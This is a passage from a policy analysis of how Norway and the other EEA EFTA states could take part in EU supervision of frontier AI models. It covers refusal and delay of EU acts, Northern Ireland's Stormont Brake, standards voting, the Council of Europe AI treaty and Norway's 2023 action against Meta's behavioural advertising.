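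Four months is a long time for a frontier model, and the AI Office can still decline to act. Giving reasons at least makes inaction harder to hide. An EU government that disagreed could try to sue the Commission in the Court of Justice for failing to act, but Norway could not do so on the same terms.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national authority, and the AI Office can act on these complaints within its own field. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. In the hospital case, Nkom might receive a copy of the developer's incident report under that phrase, but the phrase would not entitle it to the cyberattack tests.

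Nkom could also lend experts to the AI Office, or carry out an inspection on its behalf, if the adaptation text extended the rules allowing this to the three EEA EFTA states. For a small regulator, seconding one good engineer to an AI Office investigation might be a better use of money than opening a parallel investigation.

### Staff and budgets

The EFTA Surveillance Authority had 90 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €23 million. Its staff cover the whole EEA Agreement, from poultry welfare to state aid for offshore wind. Complaints about internal-market rules more than doubled in 2025, to 66, and the Authority says it needs more specialists and money for its growing supervisory tasks.

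Its accounts show personnel costs of €17.6 million, or about €195,000 per employee, so adding an AI team of ten would cost almost €2 million a year at that average. That is less than a tenth of the budget, and Norway, which pays 89% of the states' contributions, could easily afford it. Recruiting the team would be harder, because people who can judge a frontier developer's safety tests can also get jobs at one.

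Nkom has the same worry. The Act requires national authorities to have enough staff permanently available with a deep understanding of AI, data and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Nkom questioned whether Norway could build that expertise in many regulators at once, because they might compete for the same people. It suggested concentrating more of it in its own organisation, at least at first. This would also enlarge Nkom's role, but the argument is sound for a country of Norway's size.

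Nkom did not estimate how many people it would need. Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, supported Nkom's coordinating role but doubted that it had the resources for all the tasks it was being given. Nkom said it would prioritize guidance over fines in the first phase, so developers are unlikely to face aggressive enforcement in Norway soon.

The AI Office has more tools, but the Omnibus has also given it more work. Besides models, it now supervises a large group of AI systems and is responsible for the independent checks that some of them need before sale. The amended Act requires that the Office have adequate resources, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Act sets no staffing level or budget and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The Office can recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules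 on AI systems.

### Is one supervisor safer than two?

Expertise is the best argument for central supervision. There are few frontier developers, and each sells its models across Europe. One well-staffed team could compare the developers' tests and learn from each case. Thirty small teams would mostly repeat each other's questions, and each would hold a copy of documents that might help an attacker.

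A small regulator may also be easier to intimidate. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, argued that independent regulators matter partly because other countries might otherwise see decisions against their companies as political. A fine on an American developer would be a much bigger diplomatic problem for Norway alone than for the EU.

The same point can count against centralisation, though. The Commission supervises American developers and also negotiates with Washington on trade. If it went easy on a developer for the sake of a trade deal, no national authority could open its own case under the model rules. The AI Office could also miss a mistake in a developer's assessment of its own model if only one overworked team reads the report.

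A second reader would need a few capable people and access to the documents to notice that a developer had tested its safeguards only in English, or had given no reason for its safety margin. It would not need to rerun the cyberattack tests or match the AI Office's laboratory. A second body with power to issue conflicting orders would need far more staff, and it could give developers a reason to delay releases in the three states without making the model any safer.

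On balance, the AI Office should keep the power to decide, and the three states should press for the right to read the documents it receives. The financial template comes close to this, because the documents pass through the Authority on their way to Brussels. But the Authority would have to hire people who can understand them, or it would probably sign whatever the AI Office drafted.

The negotiators could ask the AI Office to send copies of its incident reports to the authority in the country where the harm occurred. This would place no new duty on developers, so adaptation text should be able to provide for it.

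## Can a taker refuse, delay or alter an EU rule?

The EU could turn down a request for such a clause, and the three EEA EFTA states would then have to decide whether to hold out. They can refuse an EU act because nothing enters the EEA Agreement without their consent, but in more than thirty years they have almost never openly refused one. They often delay acts, sometimes for so long that the delay works like an exemption. They have rarely changed what an act requires of companies, and their clearest success has been to change which body issues orders to them.

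### What refusal costs

Article 102 of the Agreement sets out what happens when the two sides can't agree on a new EU act. The EEA Joint Committee has to look for another way to keep the Agreement working, for instance by recognising the states' existing law as equivalent. It has six months from the day the matter reaches it, or until the act takes effect in the EU if that is later. If it has decided nothing by then, the part of the Agreement that the new act affects is provisionally suspended after another six months.

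The suspension takes effect without a vote unless the committee acts to prevent it, so the EU would only have to wait. One state's refusal would also harm the other two, because the three take a common position. People and companies would keep the rights they had already acquired.

The consequences of refusing therefore depend on which part of the Agreement is affected, which the two sides have to assess together. With the AI Act, the three states could argue that there is almost nothing to suspend, since the Agreement contains no earlier AI law. The EU could reply that the Act is closely linked to its product-safety laws on machinery and medical devices. Those laws let a Norwegian manufacturer sell across the single market without a second round of checks, and losing them would hurt many firms unconnected to frontier AI.

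No suspension has ever taken effect. The two sides usually leave a disputed act "under discussion" without starting the period that could end in suspension. This lets the three states avoid an open refusal and the EU avoid a gap in its single market. As a result, nobody knows how hard the EU would press.

Norway has twice commissioned an official review of its EEA membership. The 2012 review, *Outside and Inside*, described Norway's adoption of EU rules without a vote as the most problematic feature of the arrangement. Supporters of the EEA Agreement had always pointed to the right of refusal as the safeguard against this. The 2024 review, by a committee that Line Eldring chaired, put more weight on getting involved earlier and on using the choices that EU acts leave to each state. Neither review treated refusal as something to use routinely.

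### What the takers got in five disputes

The table covers five disputes, with the two rounds over energy on separate lines.

| EU rule | Course of the dispute | What the takers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Third Postal Directive (2008) | Norway refused in May 2011 and gave way after a change of government in 2013 | Time |
| Data Retention Directive (2006) | Still outside the Agreement when the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in April 2014 | Time, and in the end a complete escape |
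| EU financial supervisors (2010) | Part of the Agreement from September 2016 | A change in who gives the orders |
| Third energy package (2009) | In force in the three states from October 2019 | Time, and a similar change in who gives the orders |
| Clean energy package (2018–19) | Three directives entered the Agreement in July 2025; the main electricity laws were still waiting in May 2026 | Time |
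| Regulation on genetically modified food (2003) | Still waiting in May 2026 | An exemption in practice, though not in law |

An EU postal directive required states to open the delivery of letters under 50 grams to competition. Norway's Labour Party feared that this would harm rural deliveries and postal workers' conditions, and its congress voted against the directive in April 2011. The next month the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the EU that Norway would not adopt it. The EU did not suspend any part of its agreement with Norway in response. A Conservative-led government took office in October 2013 and withdrew the refusal within weeks, and a new postal law ended the monopoly in January 2016. Most EU members had to open their markets by the end of 2010, so Norway's postal service kept its monopoly for about five extra years.

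**Data retention.** The Data Retention Directive obliged telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and internet connections for between six months and two years. Many Norwegians opposed it on privacy grounds, but parliament voted for it in April 2011. The government then kept postponing the start, and the Joint Committee never incorporated the directive. In 2014 the Court of Justice found that it violated fundamental rights. Norway escaped the rule because implementation was slow and others challenged the directive in court, a combination that a government can hardly plan on.

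**Financial supervisors.** The EU set up three agencies after the financial crisis and gave them power to bind national authorities and, in some cases, companies. Constitutional limits on transferring powers made this hard for Norway to accept, and Iceland had similar difficulties. The agencies began work in January 2011, but finance ministers did not agree until October 2014 to have the EFTA Surveillance Authority issue the decisions. The Joint Committee adopted the arrangement two years later. The dispute delayed many other financial laws.

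The compromise didn't change the rules that banks had to follow. But the three states did alter the EU's system by citing a constitutional limit, which the EU could accept as a genuine obstacle. Such a limit also binds the next government, whereas the postal refusal rested on a party's policy and ended when that party lost office.

**Energy.** The third energy package took ten years to reach the three states, partly because of an argument over ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. They settled it much as they had settled the financial dispute, with the Surveillance Authority issuing the binding decisions. The Centre Party left Norway's coalition government on 30 January 2025 because Labour wanted to adopt three directives from the next package, on renewable energy, energy efficiency and buildings. Støre, by then prime minister, continued to govern without it and said Labour would not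 adopt the rest of the package during the next parliamentary term.

The three directives entered the Agreement that July, according to EEA Council minutes (2026). By then the EU had adopted newer versions of all three. In May 2026, the EEA Joint Committee still listed the package's electricity regulation, electricity directive and new ACER rules as unresolved. The dispute broke up a coalition and delayed adoption by several years, but it did not lead to a lasting exemption.

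**Genetically modified food.** Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires modified products to be judged on their benefit to society and contribution to sustainable development, as well as their safety. Norway has not approved any genetically modified food for sale. The EU's 2003 regulation would introduce an approval system with less room for social benefit and sustainability, and the three states have not adopted it in more than twenty years. At the EEA Council's meeting in November 2025, the EU side singled out the acts on genetically modified food as the oldest still pending, while Iceland's foreign minister spoke of "positive developments". The exemption depends on the EU continuing to tolerate the delay.

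### Ferro-alloys and the EU's own escape clause

The EU can also withhold some of the market access it gives in return for adopting its rules. In the same week as that November meeting, the Commission imposed safeguards on imports of ferro-alloys, which are used in steelmaking. The measures limit how much foreign producers, including those in Norway and Iceland, can sell in the EU without paying extra duty.

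The Commission relied on Article 112, which lets either side act alone against serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties that are likely to persist. Iceland's foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, told the meeting that the Commission had used the article for the first time "to suspend fundamental rights that we enjoy". Her Norwegian counterpart, Espen Barth Eide, argued that the conditions for using it were not met and that the Commission had repurposed it to extend a worldwide trade measure to its own single market.

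Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner present, answered that the Agreement permits safeguards and that the three states belong to the internal market but not to the EU's common trade policy. He added that the EU had exempted them from its steel safeguards, which he said was not easy to explain to other trading partners.

All three states had objected beforehand, but the Commission went ahead. The Agreement allows them to respond with proportionate measures of their own. At the meeting, Gunnarsdóttir said they were still assessing their options, and Eide asked for consultations every three months and closer technical talks on trade.

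The Commission acted to protect EU producers, not to punish a refusal, so the episode is only weak evidence of how it would respond if Norway turned down the AI Act. But Gunnarsdóttir stressed that the Icelandic and Norwegian producers already followed the same rules as their EU competitors, and this did not protect them. The Commission also used a power it had not used for three decades. A Norwegian minister considering refusing an act now has less reason to assume that the EU would never let an Article 102 suspension take effect.

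### Northern Ireland's two ways to object

Northern Ireland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom but still applies many EU rules on goods, so that the border with Ireland can stay open. The Windsor Framework, a 2023 deal between the UK and the EU, gives members of the Northern Ireland Assembly one way to object when the EU changes an existing law and another when it adds a new one.

A change to a law already on the Framework's list applies automatically unless the UK blocks it through the Stormont Brake. As the Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains, 30 Assembly members from at least two parties must request the Brake. The UK government must then find that the new version differs significantly from the old one and that the change would have a significant and lasting impact specific to everyday life in Northern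 Ireland. If it notifies the EU within two months of the law's publication, the old version stays in force.

A wholly new law applies only if the UK and the EU both agree to add it. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, ministers normally need the Assembly to approve the addition first, through an "applicability motion" supported by both unionists and nationalists. But the government can agree without one in exceptional circumstances, or if the law would not create a new regulatory border with Great Britain.

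That second exception decided the first case. In March 2024 the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) used an applicability motion to oppose an EU rule protecting the names of regional craft products, as The Irish Times' *DUP will oppose extension of EU regulation to North says Donaldson* (2024) reported. The motion failed to win cross-community support, so unionists kept the rule out for about a year. The government then added it anyway, after concluding that it would not materially impair trade with Great Britain, according to BBC News' *EU rule to apply in NI despite unionist opposition*.

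Assembly members have had no more success with the Stormont Brake. Early in 2025, the UK government refused to use it against new rules on chemical labelling, although every eligible unionist member had backed the request. In November 2026, 34 members tried to stop a reform of EU customs law. The Northern Ireland secretary rejected their request twelve days later because the legal conditions "have not been met in full" (Bryant, 2026, *Stormont Brake*). Bryant also argued that the reform would simplify matters for traders. Deb and McManus (2026), in *European Commission Work Programme 2027*, a research paper for the Assembly, note that the final decision rests with the UK government. That government has its own relationship with the EU to consider, whereas Norway's parliament has no higher authority that can overrule it in this way.

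#### The AI Act in Belfast

Both procedures apply to the AI Act. A few of its articles amend older EU laws that Northern Ireland already follows, on vehicles and other equipment. The UK Government (2024) told the Assembly in July that those articles would come under the Brake, while the rest of the Act would need UK consent.

The EU asked for that consent in April 2025. Under the draft in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025), Northern Ireland would apply the Act only so far as it sets conditions for placing products on the market, or for putting them into service where this affects the free movement of products. The UK called the rules complex and asked for a formal exchange of views. In March 2026 a technology minister told parliament that the government was still assessing the proposal (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

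The UK and the EU adopted a decision on AI on 10 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026), which does not mention a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly. The UK had delayed the proposal for almost nineteen months, but Northern Ireland still reached this stage before Norway.

If the final terms follow the 2025 draft, they clearly cover AI inside a factory robot, but it is much less clear that they cover a subscription chatbot. The draft's preamble mentions services that affect the movement of products, which leaves room to argue that chatbots are covered. The duties on frontier developers fit awkwardly into a test about products because they concern the model itself. In Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, Irish AI lawyer Barry Scannell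 called the EU's proposal more symbolic than commercially necessary, because local firms that sell AI products in the EU have to comply anyway.

Once the Act is added, later amendments to the parts Northern Ireland has taken on will normally apply automatically, and the Brake will be the only way to object to them.

#### The inquiry into the Digital Omnibus

The Assembly got a little practice at scrutinising EU AI rules in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amends both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, which Northern Ireland already followed. The committee could examine only the change to the Machinery Regulation, in Article 3. That change requires the Commission to write health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The Cabinet Office (2026) expected these by August 2028, and only for machines that use AI as a safety component and already need an outside check.

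The committee's ten-day public survey received no replies, though the UK's data-protection regulator responded by email. On its lawyers' advice, the committee found that the amended law did not differ significantly from the old one. It also decided that only a negative impact could count towards the Brake. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record that members voted four to three that there would be no such impact. The majority came from Sinn Féin and the Alliance Party. The three DUP members had wanted to say that the committee could not reach a view.

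The committee published its report on 27 August, and the period for using the Brake ended on 24 September. A request would have had little chance, since the committee had found that neither condition was met. Even a successful request would have achieved little because, as the Cabinet Office pointed out, manufacturers need a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. A firm that ignored the AI requirements would probably struggle to get one from an outside assessor, even if those requirements did not apply in Northern Ireland.

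The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, may be a better test of refusal. At the November meeting, the UK and the EU did not add it to the Framework. They agreed to "examine all possibilities" for keeping the Framework working, wording close to that of Article 102. If they can't settle the matter within a reasonable time, the EU can take remedial measures under the Framework.

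### Could saying no make frontier AI safer?

Refusing an EU rule usually would not improve safety. If Norway refused the AI Act, frontier developers would have fewer duties in Norway and the same duties in the EU, so they would have no reason to test a model more carefully. Delay has the same effect for as long as it lasts.

Genetically modified food is the exception, because there the refusal protected a national rule that was stricter than the EU's. The AI Act harmonises rules across the single market and generally prevents states from adding their own requirements on matters it covers, so if Norway stayed outside the Act, it could require a safety test that the EU does not. But seed companies responded to Norway's food rules by not selling modified food there, rather than by changing how they develop crops. That keeps the food out of Norway, whereas a frontier model can cause harm in a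 country where it isn't sold.

A taker could also refuse an amendment that weakens a rule it has already adopted. Suppose the EU dropped the duty to report serious incidents involving frontier models. If the three states had incorporated the original Act, they could refuse the change and keep the old duty in the Agreement, at least until a suspension took effect. A developer with a reporting process in place might find it cheaper to keep filing reports than to leave the market, and those reports would be useful beyond Norway. I would not expect developers to stay for an expensive duty, such as delaying a release. The EFTA Surveillance Authority would have to enforce either duty without drafts from the AI Office.

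Northern Ireland's Brake is poorly suited to blocking an EU change that weakens rules for frontier models. It can be used only against a change with an impact specific to everyday life in Northern Ireland, and weaker rules would affect people everywhere in much the same way. The case is hypothetical so far, because the Digital Omnibus left the main duties on frontier developers in place.

Some governments may prefer to wait in case the EU improves a rule or drops it, as happened with data retention. At the November 2025 meeting, Claude Véron-Réville, of the EU's diplomatic service, criticised a "wait-and-see" approach to acts that the EU plans to simplify. Waiting can save a small ministry from legislating twice, but it gives developers no reason to change anything.

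Delay is more promising as a way to get something added. The best precedent is the case of the financial supervisors, in which the EU accepted the same constitutional difficulty that the Commission's exclusive power over frontier models raises. While the two sides work out who issues the orders, the three states could press for access to safety and incident reports, which would not remove any rule.

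Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have modest bargaining power. The EU wants the same rules across the single market, but it can supervise frontier developers without Norway, and Norwegians go without the AI Act's bans and transparency rights while the talks last. The three states would do better to ask for one or two precise clauses early in the negotiation than to delay the whole Act to get them.

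## Can takers influence the rules before they are adopted?

The EU is most open to a new clause while it is still drafting an act. The three EEA EFTA states can take part in drafting in several ways, known as decision-shaping, although they have no vote when the EU adopts the law. Norway used some of these on the AI Act, but there is no evidence that any of the three states changed the duties on frontier developers. Norway and Iceland do have votes in the organisations that write the Act's technical standards, but so far those standards do not cover frontier models.

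### Ways to be heard without a vote

Article 99 of the EEA Agreement requires the Commission to seek informal advice from experts in the three states when it drafts a law in a field the Agreement covers. Article 100 requires it to involve those experts as widely as possible when it later prepares detailed rules. Committees of national officials vote on many of those rules, and the three states can take part but not vote. The AI Act has such a committee, and Europalov's *Kunstig intelligens, komiteen for (C129100)* lists Norway's digitalisation ministry as responsible for Norwegian participation.

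Norway also seconds officials to the Commission, where they learn about planned rules early and may help write them. During their secondment they take instructions from the Commission, so they can explain how a draft would work in the EEA but can't negotiate for Norway.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can send the EU a joint position paper, called an EEA EFTA comment, at any point before adoption. They can also lobby member states directly. *Law-making in the EEA* (Sloboda 2024) describes how Norway cultivates ties with the Nordic members and with countries about to hold the Council's rotating presidency.

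These channels matter most early on. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually negotiate the final text of a major EU law in trilogues, closed meetings to which the three states have no access. If the states have not settled a concern by then, they depend on one of the participants to raise it.

### Do EEA EFTA comments change EU law?

Sloboda found 273 comments on EFTA's website from 1994 to 2024, or about nine a year. Roughly half concerned draft legal acts, and most of the rest concerned strategies and other policy papers. None was longer than twenty pages. Some only welcomed the Commission's plans, and Sloboda doesn't think these should be called comments.

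He concludes that the effect on the final law is "very difficult to measure". When several governments and lobby groups ask for the same change, nobody can easily tell whose request mattered. He reports that the Commission responds to comments more often than it used to, but his source is a 2009 EFTA bulletin, which is neither recent nor independent. He counts the comments and sorts them by subject but doesn't check them against the laws that followed. A stronger test would be to look for a request that only the three states had made and that then appeared in the law.

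The Digital Services Act shows why it is hard to tell whether a taker influenced a rule. Norway wrote a separate paper in February 2022 calling for a ban on behavioural advertising aimed at children, according to Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2024), a briefing by the Norwegian parliament's staff. The final Act bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but the European Parliament had already voted for such a ban in January.

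Comments can also come late. The *EEA EFTA Comment on Digital Markets Act* (2021), from the Standing Committee of the EFTA States, is dated 10 November, almost eleven months after the Commission's proposal. By 18 November, the member states had reached a preliminary agreement on their position. A detailed request that arrived between those dates was unlikely to change it.

### What the three states asked for on AI

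In June 2020, the three states responded jointly to the Commission's white paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the AI Act. According to the summary in *EEA EFTA Comment on Artificial Intelligence and Data Strategy* (Bårdsen, 2020), they supported a risk-based approach and thought existing law already covered many of the issues. The Act sorted AI uses by risk, but the white paper had already proposed that.

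Norway sent the Commission its own position on the draft Act in August 2021, after seeking input from its data-protection authority (Datatilsynet, 2021) and others. It called the proposal balanced and commented on the definition of AI and the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It also asked for representation on the AI Board, the body of national representatives that advises the Commission, and for the Board to have more autonomy.

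Norway got part of both requests. The three states now have observer seats. The Commission had proposed to chair the Board itself, but under the final Act a member state does. According to Stortinget's briefing, the final text also sets out the Board's tasks much more clearly, though the Commission remains central to enforcement. But the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for a more autonomous board in very similar words in a joint opinion in June 2021, so the change is poor evidence of Norwegian influence. The observer seats are better evidence, although the EU often admits the three states to such bodies anyway.

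Neither request concerned frontier models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament put forward such rules in June 2023, and several large member states resisted them for fear of holding back Europe's own AI industry. The Parliament and the Council agreed on rules in a trilogue that December. Norway had therefore commented on a draft without the duties that matter most for safety, and it had no seat in the negotiation that produced them.

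Norway was also slow to decide whether the Act concerned it. The government's working group found the Act EEA-relevant only shortly before the final deal. The Eldring committee criticised the government's general tendency to say that it couldn't assess an act's relevance until the EU had adopted it, which the committee considered too late.

In April 2024 Grunde Almeland, a Liberal member of parliament, asked whether it was a problem that the EU did not invite Norway into the discussions on AI. Karianne Tung replied for the government that Norway followed the work closely through official groups, its counsellor in Brussels, Nordic colleagues and its standards body. These are good ways to find out what the EU is planning. In the briefing's account, she gave no example of a clause that Norway had changed.

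#### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

Outsiders had a more open route to influencing the safety code, since independent experts drafted it and took written comments from a wide range of people. Norway's ministry publicised the Commission's consultation on the code in September 2024. The three states also attended the Board meeting of 24 March 2025 where the third draft was discussed, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). The minutes do not record which country made which comment, and no clause in the final code is known to have come from any of the three. A Norwegian researcher may have improved the code, but that would not show that the Norwegian state had influence over it.

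There is even less record of EEA EFTA input on the Digital Omnibus. The EEA Joint Committee's list of EEA EFTA comments received between November 2025 and May 2026 covers roadworthiness tests, critical medicines, space and EU spending programmes, but not the Omnibus. Draft conclusions from the EEA Council (2025) welcomed the EU's omnibus proposals in general as a way to simplify rules, but officials circulated the draft six days before the Commission published its proposal on AI. Norway opened a public consultation only after the EU had adopted the changes.

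### The observer seats on the AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) gave Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway observer status in its first rules of procedure. Their officials may join discussions and offer expertise in the Board and its sub-groups, but they may not vote. A member can ask the chair to exclude observers from all or part of a meeting. Excluded observers then receive minutes without the parts they missed. Three member states together can ask for a new agenda item, but the rules do not give observers that right.

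The European Commission's page about the Board, which met for the tenth time on 18 November 2026, still lists the EEA EFTA countries as observers. An earlier Commission attendance list shows Norway represented by its digitalisation ministry, Iceland by its mission to the EU, and Liechtenstein by its office for financial innovation and digitalisation.

Lacking a vote matters less on the Board than it would in the Council, because the Board mainly gives advice and tries to work by consensus. The greater benefit of attending is probably access to information. At the March 2025 meeting, the AI Office's safety team briefed the Board on recent technical developments, and the Norwegian official present could hear the same briefing as the German one.

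Members can also contribute to codes of practice through the Board. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* reports that the drafters of a 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content used contributions that member states had sent in this way. If the Commission reopens the safety code, an observer could try to submit a well-drafted paragraph on incident reports through the Board too. Sponsorship by a member state would help, because even members can struggle to be heard. In March 2025, several of them asked for more consultation and more time to respond.

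### Norway and Iceland can vote on technical standards

A technical standard spells out how to meet a general legal duty. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and a standard can explain how to test for this. Using the standard is voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Many companies will find this the easiest way to comply, which gives the people who write the standard a good deal of power.

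The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, including those of Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has no member. The work goes through four stages:

1. Experts from the national bodies draft the standard in a joint committee, JTC 21. Denmark's standards body runs its secretariat.
2. The national bodies collect public comments on the draft and send in their own.
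3. The national bodies vote on the final text.
4. The Commission assesses the standard and decides whether to publish the reference that gives it legal effect.

For the vote to pass, at least 55% of the bodies voting must be in favour, and their countries must contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count in either percentage.

When the Commission requests a standard to support EU law, a 2022 amendment reserves the main decisions for national standards bodies. This is meant to stop companies from outvoting those bodies in ETSI, the third European standards organisation, which has companies as members. In its strategy that year, the Commission said that it wanted bodies from EU and EEA states to make these decisions. That would include the bodies of Norway and Iceland but exclude those of Serbia, Turkey and the United Kingdom, which are also full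 members of CEN and CENELEC.

That leaves 29 countries. If all of them voted, a standard would need 16 in favour, and Iceland's vote would count as much as Germany's in this first test. In the population test, Norway would have about 1.2% of the total and Iceland less than 0.1%. The two could decide the first test if it were close, but they could not block a standard by themselves.

Takers can probably achieve more by helping to draft the rules than by voting on them. The committee tries to reach consensus before the vote, so a Norwegian engineer who works on a clause for two years can affect it far more than a 1.2% share of the final vote can. A small state can also afford this work, since it requires a few experts with time to attend but no new regulator.

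#### The AI standards are late and leave out frontier models

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public comment. In February 2026 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE wrote in *AI omnibus* (2026) that harmonised standards would not be ready in time for the high-risk rules. The association represents companies that wanted a delay, but the EU's legislators gave the same reason when they granted one.

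The request covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The safety code, rather than any standard written under the request, sets out how a frontier developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities and protect its weights.

Norway and Iceland would get their first formal vote on rules for frontier models if the Commission requested a harmonised standard for developers' duties. The AI Act lets developers rely on a code of practice only until such a standard exists. The Board's sub-group on standards has already surveyed national delegations about what the Commission should request next, and the three states can suggest this standard there as observers.

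The existing AI standards were still unfinished almost three years after the first request, though, and a fixed list of tests for frontier models would be out of date in much less time than that. A standard for frontier models would be more useful if it specified lasting procedures, such as what access an outside evaluator must have or what a safety report must contain. Norway and Iceland would also need to make sure that the standard did not replace the code with something weaker.

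### A treaty that small states helped to write

Takers negotiate on more equal terms in the Council of Europe, whose 46 member states include Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Its framework convention on AI and human rights was the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU and eleven non-European or observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part in negotiating it.

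People from small countries held some important roles. Thomas Schneider of Switzerland chaired the negotiating committee, which approved a draft in March 2024. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, led the Assembly's review. She welcomed the treaty but thought the talks had been rushed and too closed. The Assembly unanimously adopted her opinion, with eleven proposed amendments.

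However, the larger powers decided the issue that mattered most for AI companies, which was whether the treaty would fully cover the private sector. Ævarsdóttir wanted it to, but the wording was a compromise between the United States and European states, and she chose not to challenge it in her amendments. The final text requires governments to apply the treaty to public bodies, but for private companies they can choose between applying its obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

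The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included Iceland, Norway, Andorra, San Marino and Moldova, as well as the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The US signature was welcome because most frontier developers are American, but signing alone does not oblige a country to carry out the treaty.

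The treaty's safety duties are broad. Governments must have a system for assessing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. They must also promote reliable AI systems. The treaty has no separate rules for frontier models and does not require testing them before release. It largely exempts research and development, and it does not apply to national defence.

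Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, called the draft treaty a missed opportunity, in part because it contained no "red lines" against unacceptable uses. His criticism was fair, and the final text contained no red lines either. A state could still cite the treaty to justify stricter national law, but the treaty itself gives frontier developers little reason to change how they train or test models.

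### What a vote in the EU would add

EU membership would give a small state a formal say over the next AI law. The Council normally passes laws with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, the same thresholds that CEN and CENELEC use. Norway would carry about as much weight in the Council as it already does in a standards vote. Finland, with a population close to Norway's, has 15 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament, and the smallest member states have six each.

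Taking part in everyday negotiation may be worth more than the vote. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contains Denmark's comments on the first 29 articles of the draft Act, sent in response to a Council deadline. The Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that, during the Omnibus talks, the presidency circulated its compromise text with a column for governments' drafting suggestions. Norway could have given similar suggestions to a friendly government, but Denmark could defend its own suggestions at the next meeting.

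Each member also takes a turn holding the Council presidency, which represents all the governments in trilogues. Cyprus, with around a million people, held it in the first half of 2026, just before the Omnibus became law. The presidency must represent the Council's agreed position, but it decides which compromises to propose and when.

EU membership would still leave frontier developers under the AI Office's supervision, and it would end the three states' right to withhold consent from new EU acts. It is also some way off. Norwegian voters rejected it in 1972 and 1994, and Icelandic voters decided against further accession talks in August 2026. Even if Iceland had resumed talks and joined, it would have had to accept the AI Act as part of existing EU law and could have voted only on later amendments.

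## When has a small regulator changed what a large technology company does?

In 2023, Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, banned one of Meta's advertising methods in Norway. In under four months it had the ban extended to the whole EEA, although it had no vote on EU law or on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Regulators in Italy and Ireland have also made AI developers change their services. All these cases rest on data-protection law, which gives national authorities powers that they lack over frontier models under the AI Act.

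### Norway against Meta

Facebook and Instagram choose advertisements partly by tracking what their users do, a practice called behavioural advertising. The GDPR requires a legal basis for this, such as the user's consent. Meta had relied on its contract with users instead. In December 2022 the EDPB decided that a contract was not a suitable basis. The Irish authority, which leads on Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, ordered Meta to comply. Meta then turned to "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. On 4 July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely rejected that argument too.

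Ten days later Datatilsynet used the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR, which in exceptional circumstances lets an authority act on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It banned Meta from relying on contract or legitimate interest as the legal basis for behavioural advertising to people in Norway. The ban ran from 4 August to 3 November, according to Hunton's *Norwegian DPA Adopts Measures Regarding Meta's Behavioral Advertising Activities* (2023). Meta could still run both services in Norway and target advertisements with people's consent or by using the information in their profiles.

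Meta did not comply by the deadline. On 7 August Datatilsynet decided that from 14 August it would fine Meta NOK 1 million a day, about $98,500 according to ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads*. Meta challenged the regulator in the Oslo District Court and lost on 6 September. On 26 September Datatilsynet asked the EDPB to order final measures for the whole EEA.

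The Board agreed on 27 October. The EDPB (2023) cited the risk of serious and irreparable harm to users as one reason for urgency. It also found that the Irish authority had missed the deadline for answering a Norwegian request for assistance, which creates a presumption of urgency under the GDPR. The Board gave the Irish authority two weeks to act. The authority imposed the EEA-wide ban on 10 November, 119 days after Datatilsynet's original order.

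#### What Meta changed, and why

In November 2023 Meta began asking users in the EU, the EEA and Switzerland to either consent to behavioural advertising or pay for an ad-free subscription. It is hard to say how much Norway contributed to this change. The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023) shows that Meta had announced its plan to ask for consent the week before Datatilsynet decided on the daily fine. The announcement came after the Norwegian ban but before the referral to the EDPB. The Court of Justice's judgment and the earlier Irish orders were also pushing Meta towards asking for consent.

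Norway probably brought forward a change that Meta would have had to make eventually. The EDPB's decision also prevented Meta from returning to contract or legitimate interest as a legal basis anywhere in the EEA if asking for consent proved expensive.

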